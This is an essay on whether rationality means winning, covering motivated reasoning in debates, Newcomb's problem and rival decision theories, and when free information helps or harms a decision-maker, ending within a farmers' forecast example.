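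The debaters heard an hour of opposing arguments and stayed as far apart as before, even though they took in what their opponents said and could list more arguments for the other side afterwards. Discussion probably works better for people solving the card puzzle together because they all want the right answer and can recognise it when they see it, while each debater wants one side to win. Another result from the competitions supports this explanation. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the motion gave convenient facts a credence 4.6 points higher than other debaters did. Afterwards the difference was only 1.4 points. Many debaters had been arguing against their own politics, so the contest gave them no reason to hold on to that bias.

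So if the founder reviews her plans alone, she will probably find more reasons to launch. She would do better to ask someone who thinks the launch is a mistake, provided they both want the company to do well. If she can't find anyone, she can write down reasons against the launch herself. In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, people who had to give reasons against their answers to general-knowledge questions became much less overconfident. Giving reasons for their answers made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons.

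### When winning is what the agent wants

Sometimes the contest's ranking is what the agent cares about. If the payments in the first example are votes in an election, the candidate should prefer winning 5 to 1 over losing 8 to 9, because the three extra votes are worth nothing to her if she doesn't take office. Ranking matters in the same way when there is one job vacancy, and winning matters when a verdict decides whether a defendant goes to prison. A defence lawyer who helped the jury reach a balanced view of the evidence but lost the case would have failed her client.

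People can also want to win for its own sake. If beating four rivals is worth 20 to a bidder, paying 113 for an oil field worth 100 is a good deal. This could explain some cases of the winner's curse, which Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, presented as an anomaly, meaning a result that is hard to explain by assuming that people have stable preferences and choose rationally. Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that a bidder can knowingly overpay and have no regrets. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* describes the possibility that rivals' bids lead a bidder to value an object more highly when its value is partly a matter of taste, as in an art auction. What looks like overbidding would then reflect what the object is now worth to her.

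*Pyrrhic victories* reports some evidence that rivalry raises bids. Participants in its experiment bid more when the researchers presented the auction as a contest between Stanford and Berkeley. Bidders with and without this rivalry learned to bid closer to the most profitable amount at similar rates, which suggests that at least part of the overbidding was a mistake they were glad to correct. The extra bidding in the rivalry group could reflect a real desire to win. However, the study had only 40 participants, and the difference passed a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction and is easier to pass than a two-tailed test.

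To find out which case she is in, an agent can imagine changing her rank and her results separately. Suppose the founder wants to overtake a competitor. If she would pay to see the competitor's sales fall below hers while her own stayed the same, being ahead is one of her ends, and the amount she would pay measures how much she cares about it. If she wouldn't, being ahead might still be a means, for instance because shops only stock the leading brand, and then it is worth as much as the extra sales it brings. If it is neither, she should look at the competitor's sales figures only to learn from them. It's best to do this before the contest starts, because "it was worth it" is weaker evidence coming from someone who has just won. Bazerman and Samuelson expect people who have overpaid to exaggerate the value of what they bought.

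Even an agent who is right to want victory needs accurate beliefs about her chances to decide which contests to enter. Suppose a court would award a plaintiff $80,000, and a trial would cost each side $5,000. If both sides predict the award correctly, any settlement between $75,000 and $85,000 leaves both better off than a trial. But if the plaintiff expects an award of $90,000 and the defendant expects $70,000, the plaintiff won't accept less than $85,000 and the defendant won't offer more than $75,000. They go to court and together waste $10,000 in trial costs.

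Linda Babcock and colleagues produced this kind of disagreement in a 1995 experiment, included in Schwardmann and colleagues' review of laboratory studies. Pairs of people read the file of a fictitious lawsuit, in which they would represent opposing sides, and predicted what the judge would award. Their predictions were about $25,000 further apart when they learned their sides before reading the file than when they learned them afterwards. A later replication found an effect roughly half as large, relative to the spread of the answers. A lawyer can argue one-sidedly in court, but she should estimate the award before preparing her speech.

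## Is the decision rule that wins more the rational one?

If a competitor with the same money and customers keeps doing better than the founder, she has reason to copy how he makes decisions. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) applies the same reasoning to theories of rationality and contains the first version of his slogan, "Rational agents should WIN". He proposed looking at which agents leave with the most money and inferring from them what a reasonable decision is, instead of starting with an idea of what is reasonable and hoping it makes money. In 2009 he suggested "rationality is systematized winning" as a wording that people might misread less.

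Yudkowsky wanted to compare decision rules, meaning general procedures for choosing among an agent's options based on its beliefs and preferences. Expected utility theory has different versions, which select different acts when somebody can predict what the agent will do.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. A woman has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she arrived, a predictor who is right about 99% of people guessed what she would do. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this, and the predictor can no longer change what is in the boxes.

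People who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. This gap is too large and regular to be luck. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, one box averages 1,000,000*a* and two boxes average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*). These are equal when *a* is 50.05%, so one-boxers do better on average against any predictor who is even slightly better than chance.

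Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so it uses the two averages above and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory uses the agent's credences about whatever her act can't influence, which here includes the contents of the opaque box. If *q* is her credence that the million is already there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* to her and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both, which is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*. The two theories agree about the founder's launch as long as her decision to launch isn't evidence about whether customers want the product.

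One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" James Joyce answers it in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) with a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes. On Monday a psychologist offers you $1,000. He tells you that last Friday he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted you would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. Refusing on Monday can't change whether he deposited the money on Friday.

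In Joyce's story, Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and has only that. Rachel explains that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. Irene had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were more like Irene. In Joyce's view, she is wishing for Irene's options, and she can still think that Irene chose badly.

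David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), gave the same answer more bluntly, writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Gibbard and Harper had helped to develop causal decision theory. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), they wrote that an agent making a major decision should consider what would happen if she performed each act.

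Lewis then considered whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. If they do, a predictor should be able to reward irrationality even if evidential decision theory is the correct account of rationality. Lewis imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave a million dollars only for people he expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory condemns. This story contradicts itself, because once people believe that a choice goes with a million dollars, evidential decision theory recommends it. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that rational people should ever expect the irrational to end up richer. Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

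Yudkowsky rejects the charge that the predictor favours irrational people. He can imagine a being who pays only people with a certain gene, or only those who list their options alphabetically and choose the last one, but Newcomb's predictor pays anyone he expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. Yudkowsky allows that a rational person might envy somebody's genes if the payment depended on them, but he says she should never envy a mere choice, because she could make the same one herself. Rachel's answer is that by Monday the choice Irene had is no longer open to her.

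Both sides agree that someone who can commit before the prediction should commit to taking one box, since this causes the predictor to put the million in. They disagree only about someone who had no chance to commit beforehand.

### Cases where other rules lose

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The woman can see whether the million is there, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. Whether the second box is full or empty, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking only the second. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking both, as causal decision theory does. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually find the second box empty. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene concludes that one-boxers' winnings in the original problem don't vindicate evidential decision theory, because its success doesn't carry over to the transparent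 version.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares designed functional decision theory for cases like this. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through, and she picks the output that gives the best results overall. She takes only the box with the million, even when she can see the $1,000 in the other. The million is usually there because the predictor expects her to do this. But she is turning down $1,000 when refusing it can no longer gain her anything. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius has called people who endorse this "insane". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that one-boxers do better in the transparent case, but still considers their choice irrational.

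Evidential decision theory also does badly in a betting example by Arntzenius, which Schwarz describes in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), a blog post that borrows Lewis's title. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. If he says it will, betting on the Red Sox wins $2 instead of $1. If he says it won't, betting on the Red Sox loses $1 instead of $2. Evidential decision theory recommends the Red Sox either way, for an average loss of 70 cents. Causal decision theory recommends the Yankees, for an average gain of 70 cents.

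Causal decision theory can also recommend a purchase that loses money on average. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Because she never predicts that the buyer will take both, at least one box contains $3. The buyer must therefore give at least one box a 50% chance or better of containing the money, which makes it worth at least $1.50 in expectation, so causal decision theory recommends buying. But the box the buyer picks will be empty 75% of the time, so she gets back 75 cents on average for each dollar she spends. Rachel's defence doesn't work here, since the buyer could have kept her dollar.

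Brian Weatherson argues in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?* (2024) that for almost any two decision theories, we can construct a case where the first does better on average and a case where the second does. He also describes a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. Counting cases therefore won't identify the best rule without a principle for deciding which cases count.

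### What should the comparison vary?

Greene tries to supply such a principle by treating decision theory as an experimental science. A pharmacist testing a drug varies the treatment, holds other things constant and measures how patients do. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but first has to decide what to vary.

One experiment varies the act. It starts when the woman reaches for the boxes, with their contents held constant, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. The other experiment varies the whole decision rule. It starts when an agent adopts the rule, before the prediction, and the rule affects what the predictor does. Agents whose rule recommends one box tend to get $1 million, whether or not they can see inside that box. Greene thinks the choice between these experiments explains the dispute better than any disagreement about how to define expected utility,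 because someone who cares only about causes can favour either one.

He calls a theory "success-first" if it is justified by how well the agents who use it do. The approach draws partly on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and if they pick at random, they match half the time. Most people choose heads, so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for the game is a rational one, whatever the reasoning behind it.

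The experiments need controls, so Greene assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. Otherwise, an agent's ignorance could make a good rule look bad. He also excludes cases where the payoff depends on which theory the agent follows. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths don't count against the theory, just as a flu drug's poor results wouldn't count against the drug if someone had poisoned all the patients who took it.

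Success-first theories differ from evidential decision theory on a well-known example about smoking. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she believes it is correlated with lung cancer only because one condition tends to cause both. Critics worry that evidential decision theory implies she should abstain, since smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. But neither her act nor her decision rule can give her the condition, so both of Greene's experiments favour smoking.

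The woman in front of the boxes has to choose an act, but Greene varies the decision rule because it would be odd if being rational kept people from their goals, as false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can. If we equalise everything else, the people who do best should be the rational ones. Schwarz would also equalise what is in the box, because he thinks rationality is about making the best of your circumstances, and the contents of the box are part of them. He compares the one-boxers' argument to noticing that people who fly first class are rich and concluding that you should buy a first-class ticket.

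Schwarz therefore thinks the argument depends on which agents face the same choice. Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends evidential decision theory, compares agents who have the same information. Schwarz compares agents for whom everything outside their control is the same. Supporters of functional decision theory seem to compare everyone in the same set-up, even if they find different things in the boxes.

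| What the compared agents share | Who does better with an opaque box? | Who does better with transparent boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Their information when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The actual contents of the boxes | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The set-up, including how the predictor treats each rule | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz admits that he can't argue for his own comparison without assuming his view of rationality, and he thinks the others can't argue for theirs without doing the same. He seems right about the "why ain'cha rich?" argument taken alone. The word "systematically" in the definition of instrumental rationality doesn't settle the matter, because even if it favours judging whole rules, it leaves open which situations to average over. Appeals to riches don't have to favour one-boxers either. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer ends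 up arguing that the mark of rational choice is how much wealth it creates in the long run, rather than how much the chooser has.

### Dispositions that pay

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. The second claim is the controversial one, and threats are the hardest case for it.

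Suppose a rival is about to enter the founder's market, which would cost her 40. She could threaten a price war that would cost her another 60. If rivals can tell that she means it, only one in ten enters anyway. Being disposed to fight then costs her 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, compared with 40 if she makes no threat, so it is the better disposition to have. If the threat fails and the rival enters, Gauthier's original standard still requires her to fight, even though she would lose 100 by fighting and only 40 by backing down.

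By 1993 he had narrowed his view. As Greene explains it, he now held that following a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. Someone who has promised to pay a supplier after a profitable delivery should still pay, because without the promise there would have been no delivery. The founder shouldn't fight, because losing 100 is worse than losing the 40 she would have lost without making a threat. The drawback is that a rival who knows she holds this view won't be afraid of her.

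Under other success-first theories, it is hard to specify when an agent counts as committed. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agents stick to plans they have actually made, which doesn't help them if they learn about the predictor only when they see the boxes. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agents do what they would have committed to doing given their initial credences, before they had any evidence. Whether committing to one box is beneficial depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and it is hard to know what credence someone with no evidence should have about the date. Greene finds none of these theories entirely satisfactory.

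In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit uses an example inspired by Schelling to separate the value of a disposition from the rationality of the acts it produces. An armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill his children one by one until he does. The robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold inside, since they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to run. Parfit concludes that it was rational to take the drug but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational, which makes this a case of rational irrationality.

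*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, makes the same point about beliefs. Suppose someone pays you whenever you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You would gain by becoming gullible, but the money wouldn't make the arguments any better. Someone who judges reasoning by who ends up rich could mistake these payments for evidence of good reasoning.

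Yudkowsky has a partial answer. The drug protects Parfit's man because threats can't influence him, and his ridiculous pleas are a side effect. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, so they can't reliably get the million without taking one box. This gives one-boxing a better claim to be rational than begging a robber to shoot, but the price war shows that the claim isn't conclusive. Rivals also respond only to what they expect the founder to do, yet once her threat has failed, fighting only loses her another 60. If a disposition is profitable, that is a good reason to acquire it, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether it also justifies each act that follows from the disposition.

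### Is winning enough to go on?

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 essay that "Every rule is up for grabs, except the rule of winning." Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Winning isn't enough* (2024), doubt that the rule of winning is specific enough to use for choosing between the other rules. They consider four things "winning" or "performing well" could mean.

One way for a decision rule to win is to avoid dominated strategies, which are plans certain to turn out worse for you than some alternative. Money pumps exploit people who follow such plans. But people with very different beliefs can avoid them. A founder with a credence of 0.9 in success will launch and one with a credence of 0.2 won't, yet neither is open to a money pump. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that money-pump arguments show only that an agent should behave as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, not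 which probabilities she should have or that she has to calculate with any.

An agent might not have precise credences. Suppose the founder thinks her evidence supports any credence from 0.4 to 0.6. Launching is then worth anything from −8 to +28. Under a rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every credence in the range, so she may launch or not. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that a version of this rule applied to whole plans can protect her from sure losses just as well as a precise credence would.

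Performing well could also mean converging on good results in the long run. Mathematicians have proved that some methods of trial and error eventually do about as well as the best strategy available, but those guarantees require feedback and the chance to keep trying. The founder may have only three launches in her life, and one bad failure could bankrupt her. Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety, are concerned with catastrophes that nobody could observe repeatedly and learn from.

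A third suggestion is to use whatever has worked in the past, but a track record matters only if whatever made the method work still applies. Trusting your gut may work for judging people but not for picking shares, because there was a reason for human intuition to become good at the first task but not the second. That explanation is a belief about causes, and we can't justify every such belief by the track record of the method that produced it, because we would then have to justify trusting that record.

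Finally, people sometimes reject a decision rule because its advice seems obviously wrong. Some reject imprecise credences, for example, because these can leave an altruist with no idea whether trying to improve the distant future does any good. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we ought to judge acts by their consequences, we can't also test the rule against prior convictions about which acts are right. This is their least convincing argument, because an intuition about a case can be a clue that a rule has left something out, even if we can't yet say what. They do allow intuitions to guide our estimates of consequences, but that use is sometimes hard to tell from the one they reject.

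They conclude that people also need principles that aren't justified by how well they perform, such as Occam's razor (the preference for simpler hypotheses), and favour suspending judgment where such principles don't settle a question.

Some commenters on *Winning isn't enough* couldn't tell who the opponent was, since they knew of nobody who thought that avoiding dominated strategies was enough to determine what to do. That is fair for the first sense, but it doesn't rescue the more general appeal to winning. Another commenter defended the word "winning" using the transparent boxes: someone disposed to take both rarely finds a million in front of them, and thinking about winning draws attention to this. But it does so only if we compare everyone who enters the set-up, and Schwarz disputes that comparison. The difficulty, as a third commenter pointed out, is that a precise definition of winning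 already contains a decision theory.

One exchange exposed a gap in the proposal about imprecise credences. Suppose the founder reconsiders her plan every week. She could pay a deposit on a factory one week, since launching is permissible, and cancel the next, since not launching is permissible too, losing the deposit for nothing. A defender of the proposal conceded in reply that she must also rule out plans that were dominated from her earlier point of view. So even avoiding sure losses takes an extra principle about how she should treat her past self. This supports Clifton and DiGiovanni's thesis but makes their alternative less simple than it looked.

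The most substantial objection is that someone who doesn't know which act is better may still know which plan is better. Suppose an adviser can't tell whether a charity does more good than harm, but could look up one new piece of evidence that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Without advice, a donor will give $1,000. With advice, the donor will give $2,000 if the evidence is favourable and nothing if it isn't. The expected donation is the same, but the charity gets the money only when the evidence is favourable. The reply was that research has its own side effects, which may be just as hard to evaluate. This is often true of long investigations, but the reply is less persuasive when the research takes five seconds.

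Later replies have tried to find more guidance in imprecise credences. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that one option can be better justified than another in ways maximality doesn't capture. If the founder's range ran from 0.44 to 0.9, launching would be worth between −0.8 and +82. Maximality would permit either choice, even though almost the whole range favours launching and the exact edge of such a range is vague. *One counterexample is enough*, a reply to DiGiovanni, recommends that people who can't predict the effects of their acts put more effort into staying able to correct their predictions. Both proposals would give an uncertain agent more guidance by adding principles about how to handle uncertainty, which Clifton and DiGiovanni said would be necessary.

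## Why does accurate belief usually help?

Whichever decision rule is right, how well the founder chooses depends on her credence in success. Her threshold for launching is still 80/180, or about 0.444. Suppose her evidence supports 0.4. If she believes 0.1, her error does no harm, because she would have cancelled the launch anyway. If she believes 0.45, she launches, which on her evidence has an expected value of −8, compared with 0 for cancelling. An error lowers her expected payoff only if it moves her across the threshold. She then loses the full difference in expected value between the two acts, however small the error was.

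If this were the founder's only decision, she would only need to know whether her credence should be above or below 0.444. But people rarely know everything they will use a belief for. Her credence might also affect how many staff she hires and whether she sells part of the company, and each of those choices has its own threshold. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to work out how much worse off an inaccurate credence leaves people on average when they don't yet know which decisions they will face.

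A simple case shows how this works. Suppose she will face a decision with the same stakes as the launch but a threshold *t* that could equally well be anywhere from 0 to 1. Acting is worth 180(*p* − *t*) to her, where *p* is the right credence. If she believes *r* instead, she chooses wrongly whenever *t* falls between *p* and *r*. The chance of that is the size of her error, and her average loss when it happens is half of 180 times her error. Multiplying the two gives

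average cost = 90(*r* − *p*)².

She loses 0.9 on average with an error of 0.1, and 8.1 with an error of 0.3. The loss grows with the square of the error because a bigger error changes more decisions, including some where the wrong act is much worse than the right one.

The debaters' cash prize used the same squared measure of inaccuracy, which statisticians call the Brier score. A different mix of future decisions would produce a different measure. For example, someone whose decisions nearly all have thresholds around 0.9 loses most from errors near 0.9. But Levinstein shows that every measure derived this way is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that nobody expects to do better by swapping her credence for another. On this account, accuracy measures how useful a credence is likely to be before anyone knows which decisions it will be used for.

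### Why free information pays

The founder can make her credence more accurate by getting information. Suppose her credence is 0.4, and she can run a small trial sale that correctly predicts success or failure 80% of the time. The chance that the trial goes well and the product would succeed is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The chance that it goes well and the product would fail is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Launching after a good trial therefore contributes 0.32 × 100 − 0.12 × 80 = 22.4 to her expected utility. Launching after a bad trial contributes −30.4.

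| | Trial goes well (chance 0.44) | Trial goes badly (chance 0.56) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | +22.4 | −30.4 | −8 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the trial, she has to pick one row, and the better row totals 0. With the trial, she can pick the better entry in each column by launching if the trial goes well and cancelling if it doesn't, which is worth 22.4.

The statistician I. J. Good published the general theorem in 1967. He showed that if someone can learn the result of a free test before choosing, her expected utility from looking first is never lower than from choosing straight away. It is higher if she thinks the result might make another option better than her original choice.

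To prove it, let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the table entry for result *k* and act *j*, which is the probability of the result times the expected utility of the act given that result. Someone who chooses now gets the best row total, maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*). Someone who looks first gets the sum of the best entries in each column, Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*). The best entry in a column is at least as large as the entry for any particular act, including the act she would have chosen without looking. Adding up the columns gives

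Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*).

The two sides are equal only if the same act is best in every column. Someone who has looked can still do what she had planned, and will do something else only if it now seems better.

How much a test is worth depends on how often it would change the choice.

| How often the trial is right | Value to the founder at credence 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0 |
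| 60% | 4.8 |
| 80% | 22.4 |
| 100% | 40 |

A trial that is right 54% of the time provides some information, but even a good result would raise her credence only to about 0.439, so she would cancel either way. The 80% trial would be equally useless to a founder with a credence of 0.9, because a bad result would lower it only to 0.69 and she would still launch.

Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. A bettor can consider the probability that a horse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding it, or the probability given everything she knows. If each is correct relative to its evidence, why should she base her bet on the second? Good answered that consulting what you already know is itself a free observation, so the theorem applies to it. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson, a Polish logician,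 had published a closely related argument in 1931.

Frank Ramsey had found a proof even earlier, in a note from the 1920s that was not published until 1990, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. He showed that the expected utility of a person's best act, graphed against her credence, curves upwards. The founder's graph is flat at 0 up to a credence of 0.444 and then rises steeply. A trial moves her credence to either 0.727 or 0.143, which average out at the 0.4 she started with. At 0.4, the straight line between those two points on the graph is 22.4 above the graph, and this gap is what she gains from the trial.

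The trial raises her expected payoff, but it can still leave her worse off. There is a 12% chance that it goes well for a product that will fail, and she would then have been better off not running it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that even true information can leave someone worse off. Suppose it is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in the sun, 6 in the wind and 1 in the rain, which averages 7, so you stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go, but if it turns out to be windy you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had by staying in.

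Pettigrew also traces the gain to an extra option. Looking first lets the founder launch if the trial goes well and cancel otherwise. If she could sign a contract that put the product on sale only after a good trial, she would get the same 22.4 without ever hearing the result. The benefit comes from matching her actions to the facts, which some agents do without explicit beliefs.

### When looking first backfires

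In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" if it is meant without restrictions. He is right, because the proof relies on several assumptions that real situations often violate.

The most obvious assumption of Good's theorem is that the information is free. If the trial costs the founder 10, its net value falls to 12.4, and if it costs 25 she shouldn't run it. Gathering information also takes time, so a driver approaching a red light should brake rather than look for more evidence. A belief can also directly harm the person who holds it, for example by causing dread. Even free information can be a problem. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms imagines someone who can postpone a decision indefinitely and always has another free fact to learn first. Good's theorem seems to justify each delay, but a person who stopped to learn every free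 fact would never act.

Finding something out can also change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until Abbott needs it. Costello is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. A founder can make the same mistake. Suppose her credence that a launch would succeed is 0.6, so that launching now is worth +28, but a public trial would tip off a rival and cut the chance of success to 0.3. If she runs the trial and launches only if it goes well, she has a 0.24 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.14 chance of losing 80. That plan is worth 0.24 × 100 − 0.14 × 80 = 12.8, less than half the value of launching without the trial.

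The theorem also requires that people be certain they will respond well to what they learn. Skyrms describes two people who don't meet this requirement. One is a prisoner who knows that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the test shows. The other is a compulsive loser, who might draw the right conclusion and then choose the worst act available. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that much more ordinary doubts are enough to break the requirement. Even someone who always updates correctly shouldn't be certain that she will, since she might have a stroke, for example.

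Suppose the founder's trial is right 60% of the time and is worth 4.8 if she acts on the result. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will get so attached to the product during the trial that she launches it whatever the result. Launching regardless is worth −8, so the trial is worth 0.5 × 4.8 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.6, and she should turn it down. Neth concludes that expected utility theory can require people to refuse free and relevant information, and thinks this may help explain why some people avoid medical tests.

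Skyrms has a condition for when to welcome a coming change of mind. If you regard the change as learning, and know only that it will leave you with a credence of 0.2 in something, your credence should be 0.2 now. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, but this gave him no reason to think they were, so he was right to make sure that he couldn't steer the ship afterwards. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds whenever the condition does, even if you couldn't put what you are about to learn into words.

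A less obvious problem arises when a question can have more than one true answer. In an example of Pettigrew's, a man's handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. A bet on it wins 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise, which averages −1/3, so you should decline. You can ask him the colour first. He will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. His answer will be true, but if you update only on its content, your credence in teal rises to 1/2 and the bet seems worth +1/2. So you will take the bet whatever he says, and lose 1/3 on average.

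Somebody who knows how the man answers can avoid this, because he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. She takes the bet only when she hears "rose or teal", and gains 1/3 on average. She considers why she got that answer, like a bidder who considers what winning the auction would imply. Pettigrew describes a result by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield that the best plan in general is to update on the fact that you received the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. Philosophers dispute whether people can always do so. For example, someone who glances at a clock with no numbers may be unable to tell exactly what her glance has ruled out.

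### Refusing information under other theories of choice

Good's proof also assumes that people maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak's theory allows them to care more about bad outcomes, and in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) she describes situations where the risk that new evidence will mislead outweighs the likely gains from gathering it.

In one version of her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose a founder who chooses this way has a credence of 0.9 in success, and values success at 100 and failure at −80. Launching is worth −80 + 0.9² × 180 = 65.8 to her. She could first run a free trial that is right 85% of the time. If it went badly, her credence would fall to about 0.61 and launching would be worth about −12, so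 she would cancel.

With the trial, she has a 98.5% chance of avoiding a failed launch and a 76.5% chance of a successful one. That is worth −80 + 0.985² × 80 + 0.765² × 100, or about 56.1, so she does better by her own standard if she refuses the trial. She worries about the 13.5% chance that a good product gets a bad result and she doesn't launch it. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would not face this risk, because they would still launch at a credence of 0.61, even after a bad result.

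This founder, like Ulysses, expects to make a choice later that she would now reject. Unlike him, she expects to stay sane, since she will be following the same rule at both times. The same thing happens to anyone who weighs certainty as many people do in Allais's lottery choices. Pettigrew explains that such a person will pay to avoid free information in at least one of the two choices. Some philosophers take this as an objection to theories like Buchak's. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) instead accept the consequence, and argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when judged by the accuracy of one's beliefs.

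Imprecise credences cause similar trouble. Pettigrew uses an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One bet wins a prize if the ball drawn is yellow or black, and another wins the same prize if it is yellow or red. The first bet wins with probability 2/3, while the second wins with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A cautious person might prefer the first because its worst case is better.

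Now suppose she could find out whether the ball is yellow before she bets. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red anything from 1/3 to 1, so she will choose the bet that includes red. Looking first therefore always gets her the same result as betting on yellow or red from the start. As she sees it now, that could lower her chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3, so she would pay not to look. She could avoid this by deciding in advance to bet on yellow or black and sticking to it, but then the information would be of no use to her.

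Evidential decision theory also sometimes recommends ignorance. Suppose somebody offers the woman in Newcomb's problem a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. If she follows evidential decision theory, she knows she will take both boxes once she has looked, whatever she sees. Looking is therefore a sign that the box is empty, and she expects about $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't. Skyrms counts this against evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory gives her no reason to refuse, because looking can't remove the money. One-boxers can reply that people who refuse to look tend to leave with a million dollars, but whether riches are evidence of rationality is already in dispute.

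Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that the only theory they knew of that never leads people to pay to avoid free data was expected utility theory with a single set of precise credences that meet certain technical conditions. People have used this as an argument for the theory. Neth, who quotes them, objects that even this theory recommends ignorance to anyone who doubts her own future judgement. The objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because the founder who fears getting attached to her product could fix the problem by becoming more level-headed, while Buchak's cautious founder would have to change her attitude to risk.

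### When other people react

All of these cases involve one person choosing alone. Information can do more harm when other people know that she has it.

Suppose two farmers grow different crops, one that thrives in wet years and one in dry years. Each kind of year is equally likely. The lucky farmer's harvest will be worth 100 and the other's nothing. They agree in advance to split the harvest, so each is sure of 50. If a reliable forecast had come out before they could agree, the lucky farmer would have had no reason to share. Let each farmer's utility be the square root of what they get, so that the first 50 matters more than the second. Without the forecast, each has an expected utility of √50, or about 7.1. With it, each has an even chance of √100 or 0, for an average of 5. The prospect of the forecast therefore lowers both farmers' expected utility, even though the forecast is free,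 true and relevant to both.

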